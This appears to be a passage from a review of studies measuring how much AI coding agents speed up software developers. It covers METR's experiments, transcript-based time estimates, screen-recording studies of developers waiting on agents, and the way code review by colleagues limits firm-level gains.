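| Second experiment, new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include a slowdown. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so in conversation. It calls the experiment "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

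METR believes its estimates understate the time saved by AI, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are likely to be the ones AI helps most. They are missing mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to decline.

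A reanalysis of the public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for this. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all developers, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If developers held back mostly tasks where they expected to save that much time, the overall figure is too low. But TFD tried other cut-offs before choosing one hour, preferred those that gave larger differences, and didn't estimate the uncertainty. A rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers raises the speedup to 20%, but TFD deliberately made it favour large effects.

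The second weakness is in how time was measured. Some developers told METR they found it hard to report how long a task took because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers this less serious than the missing tasks, but considers the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

Developers may report too much time if they count an agent's whole run despite spending most of it on another task, which makes AI look slower than it was. They may also report too little, making AI look faster, if they count only the minutes they spent typing prompts and forget the time they needed to get back into the task. These errors occur mainly on tasks where AI is allowed, so they don't cancel out when METR compares those tasks with the ones where it isn't.

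METR mentions no screen recordings or activity labels from the second experiment. Labelled recordings could have shown what these developers did while their agents ran. METR says it may try time-use studies in future.

### Counting only the minutes with a typed message

The same month, METR published a study that used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions instead of self-reported time. Seven members of METR's technical staff produced the transcripts in January 2026. Each transcript contains the user's messages and the agent's actions, with the time of each.

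To estimate how long a person worked with AI, the author divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if they typed in several sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the output without AI. The time savings factor is GPT-5's estimate divided by the estimated time the person worked with AI.

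Suppose a developer types a prompt at minute 0, the agent works until minute 40, and the developer then types a second prompt. Two windows contain a message, so the method counts 20 minutes, whatever happened in between. Labels on a recording of the developer's screen would depend on what the developer did:

| Between the two prompts, the developer | Transcript method | Labelled recording |
|---|---|---|
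| Watched the agent | 20 minutes | Almost 40 minutes of waiting |
| Read the agent's code without typing | 20 minutes | Up to 40 minutes of reviewing |
| Wrote code by hand for another task | 20 minutes | Coding, but for a different task |
| Went to lunch | 20 minutes | Almost 40 minutes idle |

Ignoring the wait makes sense in the last two rows but less sense in the second, where the developer was working on the task the whole time. The method can also count too much time, because someone who types a few words every 10 minutes appears to have worked without a break.

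By this measure, the seven staff members completed their Claude Code tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have without AI. The analysis calls this a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, one staff member judged that about half the work, measured by the time it would have taken by hand, was of this kind. GPT-5 also tended to give longer estimates than people did. Its estimates were checked against only 34 human ones, and on average came within a factor of two or three. Reading without typing would inflate the savings too, though the analysis doesn't list it as a reason.

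In one of the most extreme transcripts, a user asked the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, typed two messages in all, and got output that GPT-5 valued at 785 minutes of work. The estimated time saving is a factor of 196, which implies that the user spent four minutes on the task. (For single transcripts, the estimate splits each window among the sessions in which the user was active.) Reading the evaluation properly would probably have taken longer.

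Staff who ran more agents at once tended to save more time. The author measures concurrency as the average number of agents active while at least one session is running. The person with the largest time savings, a factor of 11.6, averaged 2.3 agents, not counting the helpers that agents launch themselves. The person with the smallest, a factor of 2.1, averaged 1.05. The pattern did not hold for everyone between them, as a colleague with a concurrency of 1.26 saved less than one with 1.17.

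The top user wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let his agents run unattended for one to three hours or more while he started other sessions. But he also used Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day, compared with 1.3 hours for the bottom user, so concurrency was far from the only difference between them. Part of the link between concurrency and measured gains also comes from how the method counts time. If a user types in three sessions within the same 10-minute window, the method counts 10 minutes of work but includes the output of all three sessions. That is a real gain only if the user needed and checked all three outputs.

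The author concludes that METR's earlier design, in which developers did one task at a time, may have understated what AI can do, and recommends letting participants work on several at once. METR has since tried a different approach. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot it published in November, gave every participant eight hours of "active human time" to make the same script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers dropped out before. Active time presumably excludes the minutes when an agent runs alone, so we can learn little from the result about how long people waited.

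### Recordings of people using newer tools

In 2022, before METR's trial, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had programmers label recordings of their own sessions with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code as they typed.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) is a much closer match for today's agents. In March 2026, the study recorded ten experienced developers using Copilot's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to a web application they had never seen. Two researchers assigned every moment of the recordings to one of 14 activities. Both labelled a fifth of the video independently, and their agreement was good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). Becker and colleagues do not report a similar check for METR's labels.

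Qiao and colleagues give results for four groups, two of which contain a single developer. Developers spent 11% to 38% of their time watching the agent work, depending on the group. Weighting the groups by size gives an average of 19%, nearly five times the waiting share in METR's recordings.

Longer agent runs probably explain some of that increase, but the setting also encouraged watching. Participants had to finish each task before starting the next, so they couldn't switch to another while the agent worked, and they knew researchers were recording them. An open agent panel also counted as watching, even if the developer was looking elsewhere. Because everyone used AI, the study can't show whether watching made the work take longer than it would have by hand.

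Developers who spent more time watching the agent did not consistently get better or worse results. The developer who watched for 38% of the session passed 31 of the 136 tests. One who watched for only 12% passed 112, but could not explain the finished code and admitted not looking at any files. Four others, who explained their work well, watched for about 25% of the session and passed 104.5 tests on average.

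*Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) measured how programmers who use screen readers spent their time on coding tasks with an AI assistant. Of an average of 61 minutes, they spent 11.7 minutes (19%) examining the assistant's responses, about twice the reviewing share METR found, and 7.5 minutes (12%) prompting. The reviewing share may not carry over to sighted developers, because code is hard to skim when software reads it aloud.

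It is still not fully clear how to label a developer who does something else during a wait. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, have a useful solution, although they studied graduate students building websites. They first identify the stretches in which the AI was generating, then divide each one into passive waiting, useful work, peeking at the preview and idling. This records both how long the AI ran and what the person did meanwhile, whereas METR's labellers had to choose between "waiting" and "unrelated" for the same seconds. An AI model did the initial labelling for *One Tool, One Taste?*, and the researchers had not finished checking it by hand.

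Editor logs are easier to collect than screen recordings but capture less. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of logs from professional developers, cites earlier research in which programmers interacted with their editor for 25% of their time. Editor logs can't show whether someone spent the other 75% waiting, thinking or in a meeting. They may also miss agent sessions entirely when those run in a separate terminal window, as they did for 13 of Long and colleagues' 14 interviewees.

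### Waiting for a colleague's review

METR's participants did not count the time they spent waiting for a colleague to review their pull requests. That wait can determine when a company finishes the work, and agents seem to have lengthened it.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of code changes, task tracking and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have changed in the same way. After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks the firms completed rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger.

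They attribute the gap to review by colleagues. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Developers also review AI output themselves, and the two kinds of review may be connected. A developer who skims the agent's code saves time but may leave mistakes for a colleague to find. Lijo describes this time as moved rather than saved. Measuring how much time moves this way would require following a code change from the first prompt to final approval.

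*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that large gains in coding lead to smaller gains in released software, and attributes the difference to human bottlenecks more generally. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This means that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would use only about 2.5% more AI per hour of human work, because they still need people for the remaining steps.

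Teams can also shorten the queue by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company did not have to undo or fix a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but those measures would miss faults nobody had noticed yet.
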